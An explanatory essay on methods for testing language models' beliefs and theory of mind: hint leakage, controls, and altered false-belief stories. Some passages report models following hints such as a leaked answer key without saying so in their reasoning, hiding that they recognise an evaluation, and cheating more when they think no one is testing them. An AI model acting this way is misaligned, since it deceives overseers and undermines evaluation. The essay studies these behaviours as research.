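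The order of the options matters even without worked examples. In a set of questions like "Where will John look? (A) the basket (B) the box", a model that favours the first option will score well if the right answer usually comes first. In *HANS, are you clever?*, Ranaldi and Zanzotto (2024) reordered the choices in four multiple-choice benchmarks, and the models' scores changed significantly. The models favoured the first positions, and worked examples seemed to strengthen this bias. Asking for a chain of thought weakened it.

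When a program generates stories from templates, the templates can create unintended regularities. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of false-belief questions based on experiments with children, and all the neural networks tested on them failed. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) then showed that a system could solve the existing question sets without any theory of mind by exploiting such regularities. Methods that did well on the old questions failed on a new set that controlled for these regularities.

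A system might need only a crude rule to answer questions like this made-up one: "Sally put the milk in the fridge. Sally left the kitchen. Anne moved the milk to the pantry. Where will Sally look for the milk?" If the program writes every story from a few such templates, the system may get every answer right by naming the first container when the word "left" appears and the last container otherwise. This rule fails if Sally leaves after the move, but the templates may never produce that story.

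### How often models follow a hint, and how often they mention it

Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that the models of the time did not reliably write down what had influenced them, so researchers could not count on finding leaks by reading the chain of thought. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the positions of the right answers. As *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts, the answers shifted significantly, but the reasoning never referred to the added text.

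Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before they answer, mention hints more often than other models do. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) found lower rates for reasoning models. Across six kinds of hint, the models' reasoning acknowledged the hints that had changed their answers 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

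Young extended that experiment to 12 publicly available reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as followed if the model switched from its original answer to the hinted one. Averaged over the hints, this happened in 20.2% of runs for the most resistant model and 44.6% for the most susceptible. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

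The kind of hint mattered a good deal. Each hint appeared in 5,976 runs, and the middle column shows the share of those runs in which the answer changed.

| Hint | Model followed it | Reasoning acknowledged it, when followed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 54.1% | 79.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 34.0% | 53.9% |
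| Data attached to the question include an answer key | 25.6% | 69.9% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 10.9% | 35.5% |
| The hinted answer moves to position (A) | 3.1% | – |

A model may also change its answer at random when asked a question again, and Young did not rerun the plain questions to measure how often this happens. But moving the hinted answer to the top produced a matching change only 3.1% of the time, so random changes probably explain little of the rest.

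The acknowledgement rates are less reliable. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues reported 39%, Chua and Evans 59% and Young 74.8%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a changed model and a more generous judge could explain the gap with Chen's figure. Within Young's data, the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3% under a looser method of judging, which accepted any chain of thought with a phrase such as "the professor believes" and sent the others to a panel of three models. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but they often didn't present the professor's opinion as the reason for their answer.

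Researchers who read only the final answer will miss most mentions of the hint. In a rougher count by keywords, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Young summarises a result from Cornish and Rogers that is more worrying for experiments on belief. In their study of 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but mentioned fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A leak in a belief test is normally a helpful hint, because it points to the right answer. Studies that plant wrong answers may therefore overstate how often a model would mention such a leak.

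Researchers disagree about what it means when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint in the prompt. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can still be faithful. A researcher checking whether the prompt leaks the answer doesn't have to settle this question, because a hint that changes the model's answer spoils the test either way.

A model's failure to mention a cue in its written reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence that the cue had no effect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would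 take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing can also take account of a professor's opinion without mentioning it.

### Asking the question without the story

A model's stated reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether it used a leaked cue, so researchers have to look for leaks in its answers. An easy check is to delete the story and ask the question anyway. With two options and no story, a model should get about 50% right. If it gets 70%, something in the question or the options is giving answers away.

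This changes the meaning of the full score. Suppose the model gets 85% with the story included. If it had no help from leaks, it could reach 85% by working out 70% of the items and guessing the rest, because half of the remaining 30% would come out right by luck. But a no-story score of 70% is what the model would get if leaks settled 40% of the items and it guessed the other 60%. Adding the story raises the score by only 15 points. The model could gain those points by working out half of the 60% that did not leak, which is 30% of the test, and still guessing the other half:

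40% leaked + 30% worked out + 15% lucky = 85%.

So the same 85% now shows the ability on 30% of the items, rather than 70%. The model may well have understood the stories whose answers leaked, in which case the true figure could be as high as 70%, but those items can't show it. (The calculation assumes that the leaks work equally well when the story is there.)

The remedy is to rewrite or drop the leaking items. A single run without the story is not enough to identify them, because in this example 30 of every 70 right answers would be lucky guesses. Several such runs with the options in different orders work better, and the items to remove are those the model gets right nearly every time. On the remaining items, the model in the example would score 75%, and 50% would again be the right baseline.

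A test can still contain cues even if a model scores only 50% without the story. The rule about Sally and the word "left" depends on the story's text, so deleting the story also deletes the cue. To catch cues of this kind, researchers can run a few simple programs on the test, such as one that always names the first container or the last. If a ten-line program scores 90%, the same score from a language model is only weak evidence that it tracks what Sally believes.

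A question about a belief the model holds has no story to delete. The researcher can instead keep the wording and substitute a claim about invented places, which the model can't have a view on, such as "You believe that Tarvond is the capital of Ostrelia, don't you?" If the model still says yes in a quarter of runs, the wording also accounts for some of its yes answers to the Canberra question.

### Shuffling the options and rewording the question

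If the right answer comes first in 70% of the questions in a two-option test, a model that always picks the first option will score 70%. If the researcher asks every question twice, once in each order, the same model scores exactly 50% and never gets a question right both times. A model that guesses at random each time gets both right 25% of the time. It is therefore useful to report the share of questions a model answers correctly in both orders alongside the average.

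Four options have 24 orders, but four of them are enough to put the right answer in each position once. The answers to any worked examples should vary in the same way. Young's 3.1% suggests that position has little effect on recent reasoning models, but the check takes so little work that there is hardly a reason to skip it.

Rewording a question takes more thought, because it can give away the answer without naming it. "Where will John, who did not see Mark move the cat, look for it?" mentions no container, but it points out the one fact that solves the problem. "Where will John look for the cat?" is better. To test what the model itself believes, "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" is better than a version ending in "don't you?" A model that says yes to everything would still pass, so the researcher should also ask whether Sydney is the capital.

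Experimenters can ask a comparison question in both orders. If a model says yes to both "Is the Rhine longer than the Elbe?" and "Is the Elbe longer than the Rhine?", its answers do not express a belief about which river is longer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for this kind of inconsistency on ordinary questions, with no planted hints. It describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions, with a different line of reasoning for each. Someone who saw only one of the questions might find its chain of thought convincing.

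### Crossing the suggestion with the truth

Neutral wording reduces the influence of a suggestion, but it does not reveal how large that influence was. To measure it, researchers can put suggestions in deliberately and make them independent of the truth. They take equal numbers of true and false statements and ask about every one twice, once after a suggestion that it is true and once after a suggestion that it is false. Then

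cue effect = P(says true, given a suggestion of true) − P(says true, given a suggestion of false).

Suppose a model says "true" at these rates:

| | After a suggestion of true | After a suggestion of false |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 95% | 65% |
| False statements | 45% | 15% |

The model says "true" 70% of the time on average after a suggestion of true and 40% of the time after a suggestion of false, so the cue effect is 30 percentage points. The effect of the truth is found by comparing the rows instead of the columns. The model says "true" to 80% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones, a difference of 50 points. So it responds to both the suggestion and the truth, but more to the truth.

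If a researcher always suggested the right answer, the model would get 95% of the true statements and 85% of the false ones right, or 90% overall. The same model would get 60% overall if the researcher always suggested the wrong answer.

Now take a model that knows nothing and repeats the suggestion 90% of the time. Its cue effect is 80 points and its truth effect is zero, but it also scores 90% when all the suggestions are right. In general, with equal numbers of true and false statements,

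accuracy with right suggestions = 50% + (truth effect + cue effect)/2

accuracy with wrong suggestions = 50% + (truth effect − cue effect)/2.

A test whose hints always point to the right answer measures only the sum of knowledge and cue-following. Running both versions of the test measures each effect separately.

With 100 statements in each row, a cue effect of 30 points has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which is precise enough to detect a large leak but not a small one. Asking about each statement with no suggestion also helps, because the 30 points might come entirely from suggestions of "false" if the model already tends to agree with whatever it reads. The result holds only for statements of similar difficulty. Hardly any suggestion will change a model's answer on whether Paris is in France, so a tiny cue effect on such questions is weak evidence of how the model would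 behave on harder ones. The same crossed design is useful for checking a probe, since an opinion planted in the text can mislead a classifier too.

### When an opinion is evidence

A person who is unsure of an answer has good reason to consider the opinion of a professor who knows the subject. A model that changes its answer after reading such an opinion may also be updating, meaning that it changes what it takes to be true because of evidence. Or it may be deferring, meaning that it goes along with the opinion while still taking something else to be true. A cue effect alone doesn't show whether the model is updating or deferring.

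The hints in Young's table fall in roughly the order that someone weighing them sensibly as evidence would put them. A stolen answer key, if real, is nearly conclusive, while a model's own earlier answer adds little. The models got between 9% and 32% of the plain questions wrong, so they had some reason to trust an answer key over their own answers.

Probability theory gives a standard for how far a suggestion ought to move someone. Let a source be right with probability r on questions of this kind, whichever answer is correct. When it says that a statement is false, an updater's odds that the statement is true should change to

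odds after = odds before × (1 − r)/r.

If a source that is right 80% of the time contradicts a statement, the model's odds that the statement is true should fall to a quarter of what they were. A model that was 60% sure of the statement should drop to about 27% and change its answer. A model that was 99% sure should drop only to about 96% and keep its answer. A coin toss is right half the time, so it shouldn't change the model's confidence at all.

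To test whether a model treats a suggested answer as evidence, researchers can first measure how confident the model is without the suggestion, then attribute the same suggestion to a specialist, an expert in an unrelated field and a coin toss. If the model treats the suggestion as evidence, its answer should shift less when the source is less reliable and when the model was already confident. A model that follows the coin toss is not treating the suggestion as evidence in any reasonable sense.

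Experimenters can also vary who will read the answer. In one version, the user is a chemist who thinks the statement is false. In the other, the user has expressed no view, and the prompt reports the same opinion from a chemist with the same record who will never see the reply. The evidence is the same in both, so if the model shifts further toward the chemist's view when the chemist is the user, the extra shift looks like deference. Young's experiment can't separate deference from a response to evidence, because it varied the kind of hint rather than the reliability of one source, and a single plain answer to each question doesn't show how confident the model was.

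But updating is as much of a problem as deference for a study of what the model believed before it read the prompt. A model that updates on the professor's opinion may give a reasonable answer that still reflects what the professor thinks. Researchers have to either remove the opinion from the prompt, or vary it independently of the correct answer and report its effect.

### Prompts that give away the test

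A prompt can contain no hint about the answer and still make it obvious that someone is running an experiment. The psychiatrist Martin Orne studied this problem in people. In his 1962 article *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, he used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey the experimenter's hypothesis to the subject.

Orne was looking for a task so dull that people would refuse to continue. He gave subjects about 2,000 sheets of additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working until he came back. They were still working after five and a half hours, when the experimenter gave up. In a later version, subjects had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still carried on for hours. Many assumed that the task had some purpose, such as testing their endurance. Orne concluded that people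 who know they are in an experiment try to work out what it is for and to be good subjects.

Language models increasingly recognise tests. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy institute IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in AISI's tests but disclosed that it knew in only 2.3% of interactions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

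A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without being convinced of it, and the 96% doesn't measure how many answers would have been different outside a test. But considering that possibility does affect how to read a model's statements about its own beliefs. A bare question such as "Do you believe that you are conscious?" or a list of 200 statements to mark true or false looks like research, and a model may answer the way it expects a well-behaved model to answer in research. Its reply is good evidence of what it says when tested. It might answer differently to someone who needed the answer for some ordinary purpose, and the 96% doesn't show which way the answer might shift.

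Recognition made almost no difference in the study of time illusions, but in other cases it matters a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, then added one line at the start of the prompt saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% and 53%. The 27-point fall for Fable 5.2 is large, though this was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

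Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports the same direction of effect for covert harmful behaviour, which became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and less common when they added it. None of these results concerns statements of belief. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains of a similar gap in Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. The company found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, but gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour.

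Researchers can measure the effect on belief statements by adapting the cue-effect formula. They ask the same questions with and without a line saying that this is a test, and subtract one rate of "true" answers from the other. A large difference is informative, but a small one is harder to interpret when the model suspects a test in nearly every run, because the line then adds little to its suspicion. Embedding the question in a realistic task helps by making the comparison version look less like an experiment. For instance, a coding agent might need to know whether a year is a leap year to finish a calendar.

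Orne's check can also be used with language models. He described the experiment to people who had not taken part and asked how they would have behaved as subjects. If they could produce the expected results from the description alone, the real subjects might have done so too. Similarly, a researcher can show the full prompt to a model in a fresh session and ask what the study is about and which answer its designers hope to get. If these guesses are usually right, the prompt reveals the hypothesis, and the researcher should rewrite it before asking the model what it believes.

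## Altering the classic false-belief stories

A prompt with no hints may still contain a story that the model already knows. A model that has learned how the classic false-belief stories end can write "chocolate" without considering what Sam can see, because the familiar plot cues the answer.

A perturbation control is a small change to a test item that shows whether the answer depends on the item's meaning or its familiar wording. One kind changes the right answer while keeping almost all the wording. If the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" is transparent, Sam can see the popcorn, so "chocolate" becomes wrong. The other kind changes the wording, but the right answer still matches the label. For example, the bag might become a steel crate of masks labelled "lamps", and someone who has only read the label should expect lamps.

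Some changes to a false-belief story leave the correct answer the same, such as replacing the bag with a steel crate, and others reverse it, such as making the bag transparent. A study needs both kinds because a model can pass either one alone by following a cue. If a model always names whatever is on the label, it will be right whenever the answer stays the same. Another model might have memorised the published story and give the opposite answer whenever the text looks different, so it would pass with the transparent bag but fail with the steel crate.

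### Scoring the stories in pairs

Researchers can pair each story about an opaque bag with an otherwise identical one about a transparent bag, and count a pair as correct only when both answers are right. Like asking questions in both orders, this separates two models that each average 50% on single stories. A model that always names the label gets every transparent-bag story wrong and scores 0% on pairs, while one that guesses at random scores 25%.

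A real model may work out some pairs and fall back on a cue or a guess for the rest. Let *s* be the share of pairs that it works out. Its average accuracy is then (1 + *s*)/2 in either case, but the pair scores differ:

pairs fully right, if it names the label on the rest: s

pairs fully right, if it guesses on the rest: s + (1 − s)/4.

With *s* at 50%, both models average 75%, but the label-namer gets both stories right in 50% of pairs and the guesser does so in 62.5%. The guesser's extra 12.5 points are luck. A reader needs the score for each version of the story to tell the models apart. The label-namer gets 100% of the opaque-bag stories and 50% of the transparent-bag ones, while the guesser gets 75% of each.

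Readers can still roughly estimate the pair score when a study publishes only these separate scores. If a model gets a share *p* of one version right and a share *q* of the other, its pair score is at least *p* + *q* − 1 and at most the smaller of *p* and *q*. A model that scores 90% and 30% got between 20% and 30% of the pairs fully right, although its average of 60% looks better than guessing.

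### The dispute over the transparent bag

The dispute began with Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023). The first version of GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40% of 40 false-belief tasks, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, about as many as six-year-old children. The newest model, GPT-3.5, seemed to match nine-year-olds. Kosinski argued that either language models now had theory of mind, or the tests psychologists had used for decades did not measure it.

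Ullman responded within weeks with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, which takes one of Kosinski's stories for each plot and alters it in four ways. Every alteration changes what the character should believe. The last column shows the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to the original answer, which was now wrong.

| Alteration | Original answer | Probability |
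|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | where John left it | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | where John left it | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | where John left it | 97% |
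| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | where John left it | 99% |

These figures are for sentences about what a character believes or thinks. Results were more mixed for sentences about what the character wants or will do. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn" (58%) more often than "chocolate" (36%). Ullman had first reported "chocolate" for this sentence too, then traced the difference to an accidental double space before "Sam finds the bag", which raised "chocolate" to 53%. An experimenter who tries only one wording can easily mistake this kind of instability for a finding about belief.

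Ullman argued that a few such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised a table rather than learned to multiply. This is a good reason to look for failures, but failures can also mislead. Most people who understand multiplication can't do 213 × 261 in their heads, because it also requires a good memory.

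*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) appears to quote Kosinski's reply that Ullman had used only two of the 40 tasks. Kosinski's 2024 journal version had much stricter tests. Each task now had a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to answer 16 prompts correctly to solve one task, which a guesser would manage about once in 65,000 attempts. The GPT-3.5 model that had seemed to match nine-year-olds now solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds in past studies.

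Such strict scoring exaggerates differences between models. If mistakes were independent, a model that answered 90% of single prompts correctly would solve about 20% of the tasks, and one that answered 98% correctly would solve about 75%. GPT-3.5's mistakes may instead have been mostly on the true-belief stories, as Ullman's results would suggest. The task score doesn't show whether a model errs at random or follows the familiar plot, so studies should also report the score for each kind of story.

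In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024), Shapira, Levy and colleagues applied Ullman's alterations more systematically. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got only 18.8% of the transparent-container stories right. GPT-4 had passed most of Kosinski's true-belief controls, so passing one set of changes did not guarantee passing another. From this and five other kinds of task, Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models had some theory-of-mind abilities but relied on shallow rules of thumb.

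### Ten alterations on six open models

Ullman altered two stories and did not list every case he tried, so his results show that failures exist but not how common they are. In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) wrote seven new base stories and applied up to ten kinds of alteration to each, five of them Ullman's. They tested six openly available models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model answered once directly and once after writing down the character's belief at every sentence. The six models' average scores on the false-belief questions follow.

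| Story | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| The question is about another character | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated details added | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| The object changes by itself, like ripening fruit | 55.7% | 43.6% |
| The character relies on what usually happens | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| The character filled or labelled the container | 45.9% | 50.4% |
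| Transparent container | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| The character must infer the contents from someone's tastes | 37.6% | 25.5% |
| A known trickster describes the contents | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| The character cannot understand the label | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| "On" replaces "in" | 32.9% | 24.2% |
| All stories | 49.9% | 53.8% |

Adding unrelated details does not change the correct answer, and it barely changed the models' average accuracy. Making containers transparent or replacing "in" with "on" changes what the character can see, and the models then scored below chance. This is the pattern to expect if the models were following the familiar plot. However, unrelated details had large effects on some individual models. Mixtral's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 64.3%, while Yi's rose from 42.9% to 64.3%.

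Such swings are unsurprising because each model answered only about 6 to 14 questions of each kind. Llama 3, for example, got 6 of 14 transparent-container questions right (42.9%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 67%. The table is therefore better evidence of an overall drop than of how the ten alterations rank, and it can't support fine comparisons between models.

Two models show why the separate scores matter. Mixtral got about 13 of 14 unaltered questions right, but only 1 of 14 with transparent containers. A model that always gave the classic answer would score almost exactly the same. Random guessing would produce such a low score on the transparent containers less than once in a thousand attempts. Vicuna had the best score of all six models on transparent containers, 69.2%, but the worst on unaltered stories, 27.3%. A model that mostly reported where things really were,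 and ignored the character, would produce that result. Testing Vicuna only on the altered stories might have made it seem the best at attributing beliefs.

Written reasoning raised the average on unaltered stories by 22 points but the overall average by only 4, and lowered the score for four of the alterations. Nickel and colleagues suggest that an early detail, such as the fact that the character can't read, loses its influence as the model writes out more steps. They left out models trained to reason before answering, because they couldn't control the form of that reasoning.

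### Reasoning models and the flower on the suitcase

De Haan and colleagues tested such models. They wrote a new story for each of Ullman's eight alterations, in case his were in the models' training data, and reported scores for seven. The scores below are averages over two questions per story. They include half marks for nearly correct reasoning and for changed answers. These half marks slightly favour the models that the researchers asked "Why?"

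| Model | Five other stories | Transparent containers | "On" instead of "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70% | 0% | 0% |

The reasoning models did far better than GPT-3.5 had, except on two stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase and leaves. Adu comes back and enters the room, where the flower is in plain view. Claude's reasoning summary listed these events correctly, then called the story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

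Claude seems to have recognised the plot and given the answer that usually goes with it. De Haan and colleagues doubt that pattern matching explains the results as a whole, since the same models did well on many other tasks. They suggest that the two stories are hard because the reader has to picture the room to notice that Adu would see the flower. Both explanations may be partly right. Claude's remark is consistent with following a cue, but it can't settle the question because models do not reliably write down what influenced them.

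De Haan and colleagues' story about Adu is also ambiguous. In Ullman's version with the cat on a basket, John looks around the room when he comes home. Adu's story leaves this sentence out and still ends by noting that he does not know what happened while he was away. Someone who expects to find a flower on the chest may well look there first, so "the chest" is a defensible answer to the question of where Adu will look. The missing sentence may not matter, because GPT-3.5 kept making the same mistake with transparent containers even when John looked around carefully. But nobody can tell from these scores whether the newer models read the question differently or failed to work out what Adu would see.

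Some of the other stories have similar problems. In one, the question is whether it is true or false that Jake "is delighted" to find a shoe box he knows contains toys. DeepSeek-R1 worked out that he had no reason to be delighted, but answered "true" because it took the sentence as part of the story. In another, the question is which way Jake will turn at a road sign he can't read. He might turn either way, and GPT-5 got no marks for its answer.

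GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini all came out in 2025, and a failure on two stories is weak evidence about what later models can do. The same model can pass most alterations and consistently fail one, so a single overall score for "altered stories" may hide the most informative result.

### People fail some of the altered stories too

Ullman assumed that his alterations would not trouble anyone with theory of mind. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this by giving similar alterations to 757 people. The GPT models did badly, as in earlier studies, but the people also failed half of the alterations.

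Strachan and colleagues gave people and three language models published false-belief stories and new ones with the same logic but different content. The people and the models scored almost perfectly on both sets. Only 5 of 51 people made a mistake on the new stories, typically with an answer such as "He'll look in the room", which names neither location. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, mention the criticism that GPT-4 had probably trained on the published tests. For the false-belief task, the scores on the new stories largely rule out that the models relied on memorised wording, but the models could still have recognised the plot.

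The human results matter because a failure is informative only if a subject with the ability would rarely fail. When a model gets an altered story wrong, the odds that it is following the cue and lacks the ability should rise by the factor

P(wrong | follows the cue) / P(wrong | has the ability).

A model that always names the label gets every transparent-bag story wrong. If people with normal theory of mind get the story wrong 5% of the time, one failure multiplies the odds that the model is naming the label, rather than using theory of mind, by 20, but if people get it wrong half the time, the odds only double. An experimenter who hasn't tested people has to guess that error rate.

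Hu and colleagues note, however, that the models still did significantly worse than people on the altered stories. If people get a story right 60% of the time and a model gets it right 20% of the time, there is a 40-point difference to explain. An experimenter who assumed that people would be perfect would have put the difference at 80 points.

Hu and colleagues also explain how the wording of an altered story can make it harder than it looks. Someone watching Sam pick up a clear bag of popcorn can ignore the label, but a reader has to wonder why the writer mentioned it, since people normally mention things because they matter. In one story from Shapira and colleagues' test, a hard drive of audio files is "confusingly" labeled "video files". The engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, so the expected answer is that she believes the drive holds audio. But the word "confusingly" has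 already suggested that someone will be confused. Developers train models to be cooperative, which may make the models even more sensitive to such suggestions.

### Telling GPT-4 what the character recognises

A transparent bag tests several steps at once. The reader has to infer that people can see through the bag, that Sam looks at it when she reads the label, that she recognises the popcorn, and that she then believes what she sees rather than the label. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step at which the models went wrong. They took 14 transparent-container stories, spelled out one step at a time, and ran each version 20 times. In their example, Anna finds a container of ice cream labelled "jam".

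| What the story spells out | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She also recognises what the label says | – | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | – | 56% |

Explaining transparency made no difference. Having Anna look at the container helped, but both models still did worse than chance. When the story also stated that she recognised what was inside, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 90%. The last two rows test other explanations for that rise. Stating that she recognised what the label says adds about as many words and also mentions a mental state, but accuracy was only 27%, so neither extra length nor a mental verb is enough to explain the rise.

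A model that could only name the label would not have reached 90%. But the successful sentence nearly gives away the answer, because it states that Anna knows the contents, and the model only has to name them. Some of the gain may also come from the phrase "what is inside". Accuracy reached 56% when Anna merely visualised the contents, and a person who trusts the label might visualise jam. The most useful comparison is therefore between "recognises" and "visualises", where accuracy differs by 34 points.

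Researchers interpret this result differently. Keller and Eisenmann treat it as evidence that many of the errors come from a poor model of the physical world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. A system that has learned only from text has never looked through a clear bag. Pi and colleagues agree that the models do more than match patterns, but say the step from looking at something to recognising it is arguably part of theory of mind, and the models could not reliably take that step unaided.

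The disagreement is partly about whether attributing a belief includes working out what someone knows from what is in front of them. GPT-4 mostly failed when it had to do this, but mostly passed when it was told what the person knew. Researchers should define the ability before running the test, because otherwise they can choose the definition that suits the result.

Stories about photographs can help separate belief attribution from the other demands of a false-belief story. Someone photographs a cat in a basket, the cat moves to a box, and the question is where the cat is in the photograph. As in a false-belief story, the correct answer differs from the current state of the world, but the model doesn't have to attribute a belief to anyone. If a model fails this story too, its failure on the matching false-belief story probably has a more general cause than difficulty with beliefs.

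Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, used this comparison to examine how models succeed. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model, and looked at its attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. A group of heads in the middle layers tracked whether a representation differed from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared for beliefs, photographs and tasks with no natural language.

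The result doesn't clearly support either side of the dispute. Detecting an outdated record is a step in solving a false-belief story, and a model that does it isn't just repeating a memorised ending. But the step isn't specific to minds, and a model could answer correctly about Sam largely by doing it. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also does something specific to beliefs.

### Altered stories that enter the training data

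Once an altered story is published, later models may complete it from memory. The paper puts the story, the right answer and often an explanation of the trick online, where developers collect text to train their next models. For this reason, Ullman refused to supply a program for generating variations. He also apologised in a footnote because his own paper would probably make later research harder.

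A company can also train a model on the problems the model got wrong. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and compare it to a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a table. Whenever the program fails, someone adds the missing answer, so its score rises but it never learns to multiply. Companies can do this with models they run on their own servers, since they may update them with questions users have submitted. Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that anyone can download, because a downloaded copy stays the same.

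Without memorising whole stories, a model could learn from a few published examples the extra rule that if a container is transparent, the answer is its contents. With this and the old rule about labels, it would get every bag pair right, so even pair scoring stops helping once the altered stories are well known. The two rules would still fail if the bag were transparent but the room were dark, because Sam couldn't see the popcorn.

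Familiarity with the classic stories can also lower a score. If Claude's answer about the flower came from recognising the classic plot, then having read many false-belief stories led it to the wrong answer. A poor score on altered stories therefore doesn't prove that the model hasn't seen the material before.

### Writing and checking new stories

Changing the names and swapping the popcorn for shoes produces a story with new words and the old bag. It is better to start from what the character can perceive and find a new setting for it. For example:

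"A courier leaves a crate outside a theatre. The crate is full of masks, but its label reads 'lamps'. The crate has a solid steel lid. Dele has never seen it before. In bright daylight he looks straight down at the lid, then reads the label. He phones the director to report what is in the crate."

The right answer is "lamps". In the twin story, "an open wire mesh lid" replaces "a solid steel lid", and the answer becomes "masks". Dele looks at the lid in both versions, which avoids the doubt about whether Adu looked around the room. The two stories differ by a few words and are almost the same length.

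Each pair then needs a reversed copy, with lamps in a crate labelled "masks". Without one, a model might do well because theatres often receive lamps. In a similar example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually there. To add the second kind of perturbation control, the writer can reword all four stories without changing the answers, and in half of them mention the label before Dele looks at the lid. Ullman noticed that GPT-3.5 was especially likely to name the label when the character read it at the end.

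Two further questions help to explain a failure. "What is in the crate?" checks whether the model has kept track of the facts, and "Can Dele see what is in the crate?" checks whether it has understood that the lid is see-through. Each should be asked in a fresh session, because asking about the lid first would hint at the solution. A model that answers both correctly and still says that Dele will report lamps under the wire mesh has failed at a step much closer to belief, which is using what Dele can see to predict what Dele will say. If it gets the question about the lid wrong, the story has mainly tested its knowledge that people can see through wire mesh.

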